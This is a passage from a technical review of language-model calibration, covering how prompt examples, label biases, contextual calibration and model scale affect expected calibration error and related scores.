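The choice of examples mattered more. When Dhar and colleagues picked examples that resembled the question instead of drawing them at random, Phi-4-mini's average ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.183. On a dataset with dozens of possible customer intents, it fell from 0.212 to 0.107. A few examples can't cover most of those intents, and similar examples are more likely than random examples to include the relevant ones.

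In *Calibrate to Discriminate*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models on five classification datasets, with 0, 3 or 10 examples in the prompt. Even with ten examples, high-confidence answers were right about as often as low-confidence ones. ECE alone doesn't reveal this lack of discrimination.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Prompts can now hold hundreds of examples, but there seems to be no published measurement of ECE in base models with that many. The closest study, *Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), tested the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 7B with up to 240 examples. It averaged each model's answer probabilities over six different sets of examples and measured the entropy of the result, so disagreement between the sets counted as uncertainty.

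In general, entropy fell and accuracy rose as more examples were added to the prompt. On easy tasks such as AG News and SST-2, the first few examples produced most of the drop in entropy. On puzzles about the order of up to seven objects, the first examples had little effect, and large gains came only with very long prompts. Qwen1.5 was less consistent on these puzzles, sometimes doing about as well with 10 examples as with 240.

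These results don't show whether calibration improved. Both trends would also appear if accuracy rose from 60% to 80% while confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but the model would have become overconfident by 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues measured AUROC for Llama 3.1, using entropy to predict which answers were right. AUROC was high with few examples and hardly changed with many. This resembles the result for P(True), where additional examples improved calibration more than discrimination.

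### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues reply to the earlier finding, which they describe as a steady fall in calibration error with more examples. They point to the weak zero-shot performance of models below 30 billion parameters and conclude that a few examples can be worse than none. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the two size ranges overlap. Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 12 and 52 billion parameters. LLaMA 13B and 30B fall between those sizes, and in most tests of them ECE rose after the first example.

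The answer format is another possible cause. BIG-bench questions had lettered options, while the classification prompts for LLaMA asked for words such as "Positive" or "Neither". Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration with letters than with written-out options, but they didn't report whether examples helped more in one format than in the other. LLaMA's calibration error rose even with lettered answers on CommonsenseQA, World Tree and OpenBookQA, though the written explanations on those datasets make the comparison unclear. Separating the effect of the format from that of the explanations would require testing the same lettered questions with and without explanations, at each number of examples.

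There is better evidence for a difference between examples that only show the format and examples that teach the task. Without examples, LLaMA 30B gave its top answer on AG News an average probability of 0.214. AG News has only four topics, so if the model had given all its probability to them, the average would have been at least 0.25. It was therefore giving some probability to words that weren't topics. The average rose to 0.821 with one example and 0.865 with eight, so the model learned which answers were allowed mostly from the first example.

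Zhang and colleagues then tested what later examples add by giving LLaMA 7B either different SST-2 reviews or several copies of the same review and label.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, different reviews | ECE, different reviews | Accuracy, one review repeated | ECE, one review repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 0.098 | 74.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 | 87.7% | 0.132 | 69.3% | 0.155 |
| 4 | 91.7% | 0.108 | 80.1% | 0.117 |
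| 8 | 95.4% | 0.064 | 82.0% | 0.111 |

Eight different reviews in the prompt gave better calibration than one, but eight copies of the same review didn't, so repeating the format wasn't enough. Repeating a single label may also push the model towards that label, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the new reviews. Wang and colleagues found something similar with Llama 3.1, whose uncertainty fell when they added new examples but not when they repeated the same four or ten.

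The best-supported explanation for why examples improve calibration in some cases and worsen it in others is how well calibrated the model was without them. Across the three LLaMA models and eight datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) rose after the first example in 21 of 24 cases. The two cases with the highest zero-shot ECE, 0.261 and 0.204, were among the three where ECE fell. The pattern also appears within a single dataset, AG News, for all five base models that Zhang and colleagues tested on it.

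| Base model | ECE, no examples | ECE, 1 example | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.067 | 0.105 | +0.038 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.093 | 0.084 | −0.009 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.102 | 0.037 | −0.065 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.193 | 0.059 | −0.134 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.261 | 0.043 | −0.218 |

The worse a model's calibration was without examples, the more one example improved it. After that example, all five models had an ECE of about 0.1 or less. An example seems to replace the model's original calibration with a level that depends largely on the task. This helps a badly calibrated model but can harm one whose confidence happened to match its near-chance accuracy.

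This would explain the large improvement in P(True), which began with poor calibration. It also suggests that examples are likely to help newer base models most on tasks where their zero-shot calibration is poor. The six base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU with lettered options had a zero-shot ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, which leaves little room for improvement. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports much higher zero-shot ECE for base models sorting customer requests by intent, including 0.173 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.396 for Llama 3.1 8B. Examples should help more on that task, although the study doesn't test this.

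The models tested on BIG-bench were already well calibrated without examples and still improved, so their starting calibration doesn't fully explain the result. They may have improved because the five examples came from the same unusual task as the question. Running BIG-bench with one to five examples, once from the same task and once from other tasks, would test this explanation.

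## Why can examples in the prompt distort a model's confidence?

Solved examples teach a model about a task, but they also make some answers more probable for reasons unrelated to the question. A model may favour the label that most of the examples have, the label of the last example, or a label that is a common word. These biases can lower its confidence in a right answer or raise it in a wrong one. Correcting for them often makes the model more accurate, but not necessarily calibrated.

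### Three biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) described all three preferences in the base model GPT-3. They wanted to know why its accuracy depended so heavily on the prompt. Reordering four example film reviews from SST-2 in the prompt could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

Majority-label bias is a preference for answers that appear often among the examples. When this version of GPT-3 completed factual statements after four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, although only 24.7% should have. The same bias can make one example worse than none. On AG News, accuracy dropped from 44.7% without examples to 33.0% with one, because the model often repeated that example's label.

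Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the influence of the most common answer in the examples. When three positive reviews came first and a negative one last, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half of the new reviews were positive.

Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that were frequent in its pretraining text, so it exists even when the prompt contains no examples. On a test in which 14 topics appeared equally often, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". It tended to choose topics whose names are more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67.

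Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases together usually cause a simple shift in the model's probabilities. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for many negative reviews. Its probabilities still separated positive reviews from negative ones well, because raising the threshold for choosing "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made 94% of the answers right.

### What newer models confirm

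Majority-label bias has the strongest support. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) tested for it using four SST-2 examples with unequal numbers of each label, and found that it was weaker in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. *BiasICL* (2025) found it in vision-language models, including post-trained ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' rate of positive diagnoses rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples.

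Recency bias is less consistent. In *SMMILE* (2025), a test of medical questions with images, models did much better when the last example had the same answer as the question. But *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that adding an example tended to shift the predictions of pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters away from that example's label. On one dataset, this effect faded as the number of examples rose from 3 to 20.

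*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) offers an explanation for both directions. It examines attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompts paired sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". One group of heads, the "readers", copies labels from examples of the same kind as the question, giving more weight to later examples. Another group, the "brakes", makes the model less likely to predict the most recent label.

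When Gao and Gao disabled 24 brakes in Qwen3 4B, the model favoured the latest label. With six examples, the brakes produced a bias against that label, and with twelve they roughly cancelled the readers' preference for it. This fits the fading effect that Tan and colleagues saw.

Even when the bias averages out, the order of the examples can change the answer to an individual question. In Gao and Gao's tests, reordering the examples left the average result unchanged, but it moved the log odds of the correct label by more than 1 nat on half the prompts. A drop of 1 nat lowers the correct label's probability from 0.66 to 0.42, which makes the model's answer wrong.

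The choice of label words also matters in newer models, and how common the words are is only one reason. Gao and Gao tried meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". When the examples used these words correctly, Qwen3 4B favoured the correct label by 5.4 nats on average, equivalent to a probability of 0.995. When the examples swapped the two words, the advantage nearly disappeared, because the words' usual meanings favoured one label about as strongly as the examples favoured the other. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another bias, related to the number of tokens in a label, and illustrates it with Llama 3.1 8B.

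### Dividing out the bias

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt. For a classification task, it works like this:

1. Keep the examples, but replace the question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability the model gives to each label, rescaled so that they sum to one.
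3. Ask the real question, and divide each label's probability by the recorded one.
4. Rescale the results to sum to one.

An unbiased model would give each label the same probability when the input is "N/A". With one negative and one positive review as examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. If it then gave "Positive" 58% for a real review, that would be lower than the probability it gave for "N/A".

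| Label | Probability for "N/A" | Probability for the review | Second divided by first | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.618 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Negative | 0.382 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

The answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". The model gave "Positive" a lower probability with the review than with no review, so the correction counts the review as evidence for "Negative". With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618.

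Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities over three inputs without content, including "N/A" and an empty string. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy with four examples, before and after the correction.

| Dataset | 2.7B, before | 2.7B, after | 175B, before | 175B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.3% | 71.1% | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| TREC (type of question) | 25.8% | 38.6% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
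| CB | 43.5% | 54.2% | 45.2% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 44.0% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| SST-2 | 59.1% | 79.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| DBPedia (topic of an article) | 61.0% | 66.0% | 84.6% | 86.9% |

The smaller model gained more on five of the six datasets, which suggests that label bias hurt it more. But even the largest GPT-3 still had the problem, since it gained 25 percentage points on AG News.

An input without content isn't always neutral. Some tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another, and *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that putting "N/A" in both places makes the two sentences identical. A model may reasonably answer that one follows from the other, and the correction then treats that answer as bias. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the texts to be classified, which also captures biases tied to the subject matter.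 But *Batch Calibration* found that this method failed to remove the bias on one dataset of sentence pairs, possibly because the model was influenced by chance connections between the random words.

*Beyond Performance* (2024) estimates the bias from real text instead. It removes one example from the prompt, asks the model to label it, and repeats this for each of the others. On instruction-tuned models with 8 or 16 examples, this worked much better than using "N/A" or random words, but considerable bias remained on some tasks.

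### Less biased is not the same as calibrated

Despite its name, contextual calibration doesn't aim to match confidence to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compare it to zeroing a weighing scale, and say in a footnote that their goal is distinct from statistical calibration. They judged the method by accuracy, which depends only on which label the model ranks highest.

Their formula shows why accuracy is a poor guide to confidence. The general version applies the softmax function to the divided probabilities, raising e to the power of each number before rescaling, while a simpler version only rescales them. If GPT-3 gives "Positive" 0.99 for a review in the earlier example, simple rescaling turns this into 0.98 and softmax turns it into 0.83. Both versions always choose the same label, so they have identical accuracy, but they can't both be calibrated.

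A model can also be overconfident without favouring either label. Suppose that after the correction it answers "Positive" and "Negative" equally often, always with 95% confidence, and is right 70% of the time for each. Its ECE is then 0.25.

A preference for one label is sometimes correct. If 90% of the messages reaching a filter are harmless, a calibrated model should favour "harmless" when a message contains no evidence either way. Examples with the same 90% share could teach the model this preference, and contextual calibration would then remove it. In SST-2, which contains equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a preference for either label only does harm.

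Dhar and colleagues directly tested whether removing label bias improves calibration. They applied a method much like the one in *Beyond Performance* to the post-trained Phi-4-mini, with randomly chosen examples. ECE rose on six of the eight datasets, and the average rose from 0.257 to 0.278. The test covers only one model, but it shows that correcting label bias can make confidence less reliable.

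### Examples that resemble the question

Developers often choose examples similar to the question, because they tend to be more informative than random ones. But the model may copy the labels of these examples. *Z-ICL* (2022) tested this by putting the question itself among the examples, with either the right label or a wrong one. In most cases, the model repeated the label it was given.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used prompts that distinguish copying an example from following a rule. The prompts define endings for made-up words such as "wug". For example, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The examples show three of the four combinations of size and number, including "big one", and the question asks for the fourth, "big many". A model that applies the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the closest example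 answers "wug-or-um".

Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, and eight gave it at most 30%. Size didn't determine which answer was more probable. The base model Pythia 12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B applied the rule. But "Qwen3 1.7B" usually refers to the post-trained version, so post-training may account for part of the difference.

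Pretraining checkpoints give clearer evidence about base models. In early checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, the closest example influenced the answer more than the number named in the question did. The order reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens, but accuracy didn't rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens. A base model can therefore learn which part of the prompt matters long before it can work out the right answer.

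Copying doesn't hurt calibration if the copied label is right as often as the model's confidence implies. Similar examples also improved calibration in three other models, though by less than Dhar and colleagues saw in Phi-4-mini. The table shows uncorrected ECE, averaged over eight datasets for the first three models and four for Gemini. Most of these models are post-trained, and none is labelled as a base model.

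| Model | ECE, random examples | ECE, similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.102 |

On one dataset, similar examples instead raised ECE in three of the four models, most of all in Gemma 4, where it rose from 0.142 to 0.189. The task is to decide whether a product review describes something that didn't happen, as in "I wish I had loved this". Reviews of the same kind of product may look alike whether or not they describe real events, which would make the labels of similar examples a poor guide to the correct answer. Dhar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

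Similar examples also undermine contextual calibration. If all three examples closest to a message are spam, the message is probably spam too. But the model will also give "spam" a higher probability when "N/A" follows those examples, and the correction will divide out this useful evidence. Tan and colleagues tested contextual calibration on the two Qwen2.5 models with three similar examples per question, measuring the bias separately for each question. Accuracy fell in 10 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy fell from 74.1% to 72.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model but rose from 77.4% to 78.2% for the larger one.

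### What happens as examples accumulate

Wang and colleagues found that adding examples made base models less uncertain, but not on every question. On AG News, going from 4 to 128 examples made Llama 3.1 8B more certain on 90.8% of questions and less certain on 8.7%. On puzzles about the order of three objects, even 240 examples made it more certain on only 62.3% and less certain on 34.5%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the greater certainty to larger gaps between the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Their figures only partly support this. On the puzzles, the average gap grew in all three base models they tested. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3.1's average gap shrank from 2.86 with 4 examples to 2.53 with 128, even though its highest logit rose from 25.0 to 28.0. Raising every option's logit equally wouldn't change the options' probabilities relative to each other, but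 it could move probability from other words to the option letters, which would mean the model had learned the answer format better.

Gao and Gao's experiments suggest that copying from examples has a limit. With one example per label, their prompts produced the right label only about 20% of the time, compared with 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. The attention heads that read the labels put little attention on them until at least one label has appeared twice. After that, their attention to matching examples soon levels off. One head in Qwen3 4B put 18% of its attention on the matching labels when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so extra examples mostly divide the same amount of attention.

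Greater certainty is harmful on questions that a model still can't answer. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024), a study of prompting methods, found that more examples reduced ECE but not macro-averaged calibration error, which gives equal weight to the average error on right answers and the average error on wrong ones. Suppose a model is always 90% confident and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Its ECE falls from 0.3 to 0.1. But its confidence is still 0.1 too low on each right answer and 0.9 too high on each wrong one, so the macro-averaged error stays at 0.5. The study suggests that examples help with answerable questions but may also raise confidence on impossible ones.

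### Learning from mistakes on the examples

In Dhar and colleagues' experiments, adding examples barely changed average ECE, but on some datasets ECE moved erratically while accuracy generally rose. On a dataset of toxic comments, ECE fluctuated sharply at the highest numbers of examples. Label biases could contribute to this, since each new example changes the balance of labels and the last label in the prompt.

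Dhar and colleagues' main remedy compares the model's predictions for the examples with the examples' actual labels, as does the temperature scaling they tested. This works because a language model reads a prompt from left to right and so predicts each example's label before seeing it. If the model is 95% confident each time but gets only six of ten labels right, its confidence on the actual question is probably too high as well.

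CalibFormer, a small network with 0.61 million parameters, estimates the probability that a language model's answer to the real question is right. It learned from three language models on ten classification tasks. For each example, it receives the model's two highest label probabilities and a record of how well the model predicted the previous label. Unlike contextual calibration, it changes the confidence but not the chosen label.

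CalibFormer reduced average ECE by 41% to 73% on models and tasks that weren't used in its training. The reduction was smallest for Qwen3.5 9B with similar examples (from 0.083 to 0.049) and largest for Gemma 4 with random examples (from 0.209 to 0.055). Most of the benefit came from the record of which predictions were right or wrong. In a separate comparison, ECE was 0.181 without correction, 0.054 with the full version, and 0.055 with a version that received only the model's confidence and whether its previous prediction was right.

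These results may not carry over to base models. The three language models that CalibFormer learned from were similarly overconfident, whereas base models can be underconfident, as LLaMA 30B was on SST-2 after one example in the prompt. Dhar and colleagues artificially lowered some of the training confidences to cover a wider range of errors. Testing CalibFormer on the LLaMA models would show whether that was enough.

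## Are the calibration gains from scale only accuracy gains?

In many post-trained models, the calibration gains from scale are mostly accuracy gains, because larger models state about the same confidence as smaller ones but are right more often. In base models, average confidence rises along with accuracy, which a gain in accuracy alone can't explain. But nobody seems to have properly separated the gains due to accuracy from the rest in a family of base models. The most direct attempt, on post-trained models, used methods that can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

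### How accuracy alone lowers the error

Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9, but one is right more often than the other.

| Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17 |

The more accurate model has a third of the calibration error and about half the Brier score, although both models have the same confidence. The lower error helps users, because a confidence of 0.9 is less misleading when the model is right 80% of the time. But it doesn't show that the model is better at estimating how likely its answers are to be correct.

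The same thing happens when confidence varies. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, all the gaps have the same sign and

ECE = average confidence − accuracy.

If a model's confidence averages 0.9 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, then at 60% accuracy its average confidence is 0.86 and its ECE is 0.26. At 80% accuracy, with the same two averages, its overall average confidence rises to 0.88 and its ECE falls to 0.08.

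This equation also implies that an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed 1 minus its accuracy, because average confidence can't exceed 1. The limit is 0.60 for a model that is right 40% of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues marked this limit on their plots of calibration error against accuracy. In the mostly overconfident settings, they found little relationship between calibration error and accuracy beyond what the limit imposes.

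If a model's confidence doesn't change, better accuracy makes an underconfident or calibrated model worse calibrated. For example, a model that always gives 0.6 confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero. If its accuracy rises to 80% while its confidence stays at 0.6, its ECE rises to 0.2. This matters for base models because many of them are close to calibrated at small sizes.

### Post-trained models with almost constant confidence

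Some post-trained models come close to the constant-confidence example. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer two sets of multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both sets. The table shows the results for the Gemma 3 models on school science questions. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE.

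| Post-trained model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.94 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.95 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.96 | 0.509 |

ECE fell by 90% from the smallest model to the largest, but confidence barely changed. The largest model's confidence was also almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence.

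Platt scaling, which adjusts confidence using two fitted numbers, removed the advantage of size. After Shen fitted it on 200 questions, the 1-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.030 and the 12-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.051. Most of the correction the small model needed was a downward shift in all its confidences, which Platt scaling can provide.

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) reports a similar conclusion for 11 other post-trained models, including GPT-4o. Stated confidence fell somewhat in the largest models of some families, but most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy.

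Neither study provides much evidence about base models. The confidence a model states can stay near 90 by default, whereas pretraining directly penalises token probabilities that are too high.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the effect of accuracy from such comparisons. They compared Qwen2.5 7B with 72B, Llama 3.1 8B with 70B, and gpt-oss 20B with 120B. Judging by the prompts, all six models were post-trained. The researchers used five sets of questions and measured confidence as a stated number, as P(True), and as the share of ten responses that agreed with the first.

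In one analysis of 40 comparisons, larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger reductions in ECE (the correlation between the two gaps was −0.67). Only 15 of the comparisons were between two model sizes, while the rest were between more and less reasoning by the same model. The correlation also doesn't establish that higher accuracy caused the lower ECE, since it would appear if more accurate models were also better at estimating whether their answers are correct.

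Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found a much weaker correlation between accuracy and calibration error, −0.21, across 14 post-trained models. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the answer letter as confidence. With only 14 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the two results don't clearly conflict.

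Yang and colleagues then compared each pair in three ways:

- On shared outcomes, they kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. This kept 78% of the questions in the median comparison.
- With reweighting, they kept every question but gave the more accurate model's wrong answers more weight, until its weighted accuracy matched the other model's.
- With shared candidates, both models judged the same two answers to each question, one written by each model.

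The table shows ECE for stated confidence on MMLU-Pro, the largest of the five sets.

| Post-trained model | Accuracy | ECE, all questions | ECE, shared outcomes | ECE, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% | 0.448 | 0.283 | 0.448 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.6% | 0.230 | 0.280 | 0.436 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% | 0.573 | 0.494 | 0.577 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.6% | 0.285 | 0.341 | 0.402 |

The larger Qwen model's advantage fell from 0.218 to 0.003 on shared outcomes and to 0.012 after reweighting. The larger Llama model kept more than half of its advantage under both methods.

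In other cases the ranking reversed. Among the size pairs, this happened in between 0 and 8 of 15 comparisons (0% to 53%), depending on the measure of confidence, the measure of error and the method of comparison. Yang and colleagues found 265 reversals in 720 comparisons across the size and reasoning pairs combined. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, 122 of these reversals persisted in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were more common when the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points.

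The gpt-oss size comparison appears to contain an error. In the paper's tables, the adjusted scores for the two sizes match those in the comparisons of high and low reasoning effort. These scores would put reweighted accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, at 57% for the smaller model and 65% for the larger one. The Qwen and Llama comparisons don't have this problem.

### Reweighting makes a calibrated model look overconfident

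A fair test should give a perfectly calibrated model an error of zero, but reweighting answers to equalize accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.7 on the rest, and is right exactly that often. Its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero. To compare it with a model that is right 50% of the time, reweighting multiplies the weight of each right answer by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and of each wrong answer by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

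| Confidence | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, reweighted | Share of total weight, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 69% | 41% | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 37% | 59% | 0.33 |

ECE goes from zero to 0.41 × 0.21 + 0.59 × 0.33 = 0.28, although the model and its answers are unchanged.

The size of this false error follows from two averages. For a calibrated model with accuracy a, let v be the variance of its confidence. Its average confidence is a + v/a on right answers and a − v/(1 − a) on wrong ones. Mixing them in the proportions for a lower accuracy b gives

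apparent overconfidence = (a − b) × (1 − v / [a(1 − a)]).

In the example, v is 0.01, so the result is 0.3 × (1 − 0.01/0.16) ≈ 0.28. This error reaches zero only if the two accuracies are equal or the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. For a calibrated model, the reweighted error therefore measures the accuracy gap and imperfect discrimination.

This can explain some of the reversals. When Yang and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among ten responses, ECE on MMLU-Pro was fairly low, and reweighting reversed the ranking in both the Qwen and Llama pairs. The last column gives the formula's result for a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy and Brier score as the larger model.

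| Pair | ECE, smaller model | ECE, larger model | Larger model, reweighted | Perfectly calibrated model, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.158 | 0.14 |

Even with perfect calibration, the larger Llama model would have lost to the smaller one by a wide margin.

Yang and colleagues state that the method assumes the distributions of a model's confidence on right answers and on wrong answers would each stay the same if its accuracy changed. This assumption suits a model that always gives a confidence of 0.9, but not a calibrated model, which would be less confident if it were less accurate.

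Grouping cases by outcome can make a worse forecast look better. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared the best possible forecast of a simulated quantity with one that was deliberately far too high. Over all cases, the best forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the inflated one 6.96. Over only the cases where the outcome was extreme, the inflated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast, as a reliability diagram does, rather than by outcome.

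Their paper doesn't discuss language models, but reweighting by correctness creates a similar incentive. In the earlier example, a model that is right on 90% of a group of questions would get its best reweighted Brier score by giving each one a confidence of 0.69.

Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong has a similar flaw, because it also selects questions by whether the answers were right. Suppose two models each give every answer a confidence equal to their own accuracy, and their errors are independent.

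| Accuracy of the two models | Both right | Both wrong | Accuracy on shared outcomes | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 48% | 8% | 86% | Underconfident by 0.06 | Underconfident by 0.26 |
| 50% and 30% | 15% | 35% | 30% | Overconfident by 0.20 | Calibrated |

Both models are perfectly calibrated in both rows, yet the method favours the stronger model in one row and the weaker model in the other. The contrast sets used to compare pretraining checkpoints had the same kind of selection bias, so Wang, Hofweber and colleagues corrected for it. Real models' errors are not independent, so the distortion would differ in size.

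Having both models judge the same candidate answers is a better control because it keeps every question and gives both models the same mixture of right and wrong answers. In this comparison, Qwen2.5 72B had a lower ECE than the 7-billion-parameter model on all five question sets, both with stated confidence and with P(True). The Llama results were mixed. However, judging a proposed answer is a different task from producing one.

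Yang and colleagues describe their framework as diagnostic and advise reading the three comparisons together, but they recommend reweighting as the default. One reason they give is that it agreed with the shared-outcome method in 79% of cases about whether the ranking reversed. This agreement is weak support because both methods select or weight answers by correctness.

### Confidence and accuracy in base models

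A base model whose confidence hardly changed from task to task would have a larger calibration error on harder tasks. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between ECE and accuracy across all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, with accuracy rescaled so that chance was 0 and a perfect score was 1. This suggests that confidence was lower on tasks where the model was right less often. By contrast, the post-trained models that Yang, Tsai and Yamada tested were worst calibrated on the hardest datasets, because their stated confidence stayed high while their average accuracy ranged from about 50% to 90% across datasets.

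The BIG-bench plot compares tasks, so it can't show why a larger model has a lower ECE than a smaller one on the same task. Kadavath and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, and some tasks have few questions, which makes their ECE noisy and could hide a real relationship. A correlation can also miss a curved pattern. ECE could be low on the hardest tasks, where a model gives the options similar probabilities, and on the easiest, where it is confident and right, but high in between.

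Average confidence gives more direct evidence about the effect of model size. When Zheng and colleagues tested base models on MMLU, average confidence rose almost as much as accuracy from the smallest to the largest model in each family.

| Base models | Rise in accuracy | Rise in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B to 65B | 23 points | 20 points |
| Llama 2 7B to 70B | 28 points | 25 points |
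| Falcon 7B to 40B | 27 points | 24 points |

Average confidence rose from 0.362 in the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.612 in the largest, only 0.028 below the largest model's accuracy of 64.0%. If the largest model's average confidence had stayed at 0.362, its ECE would have been at least 0.278. Accuracy gains alone would therefore have made this family much worse calibrated. The small gap between average confidence and accuracy doesn't prove that the largest model is calibrated at every level of confidence.

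Nakkiran and colleagues found a flat calibration error for semantic confidence, which supports the same conclusion. Base models with very different accuracies were all close to calibrated when they answered directly, so their confidence must have differed too.

Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. In the six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised the Brier score by 6.5%. The comparison holds size fixed, so it doesn't show whether the calibration gains from scale are only accuracy gains.

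### Lower error at chance accuracy

In the clearest case of calibration improving without accuracy, Pythia's ECE on MMLU fell with size while its accuracy stayed near chance. But a model with near-chance accuracy can be calibrated on these questions only by giving the four options nearly equal probability on most of them, which leaves very little room for self-knowledge. For example, a calibrated model with 26% accuracy must have an average confidence of 0.26. Its confidence can't be below 0.25 on any question, because the four probabilities sum to one, so it exceeds 0.25 by only 0.01 on average. At most 4% of its answers could therefore have a confidence of 0.5 or more.

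ECE can't show whether the larger Pythia models spread probability more evenly across the options because they were uncertain of the answers or only because they had a weaker preference for particular letters. Researchers could test this by adding questions easy enough for these models to answer. If the even probabilities come from uncertainty, a model should stay confident on the easy questions and spread probability evenly only on the hard ones. Probabilities would be fairly even on both if the model only had a weaker letter preference. Presenting each question with its options in every order would also help, because averaging over the orders removes the letter preference.

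### What the Brier score can separate

Splitting the Brier score into three terms shows how much of an improvement comes directly from accuracy. Reliability, the calibration term, is the squared calibration gap. Resolution reflects discrimination, and uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

For the model that always gives 0.9, the terms change as follows when accuracy rises:

| Accuracy | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
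|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

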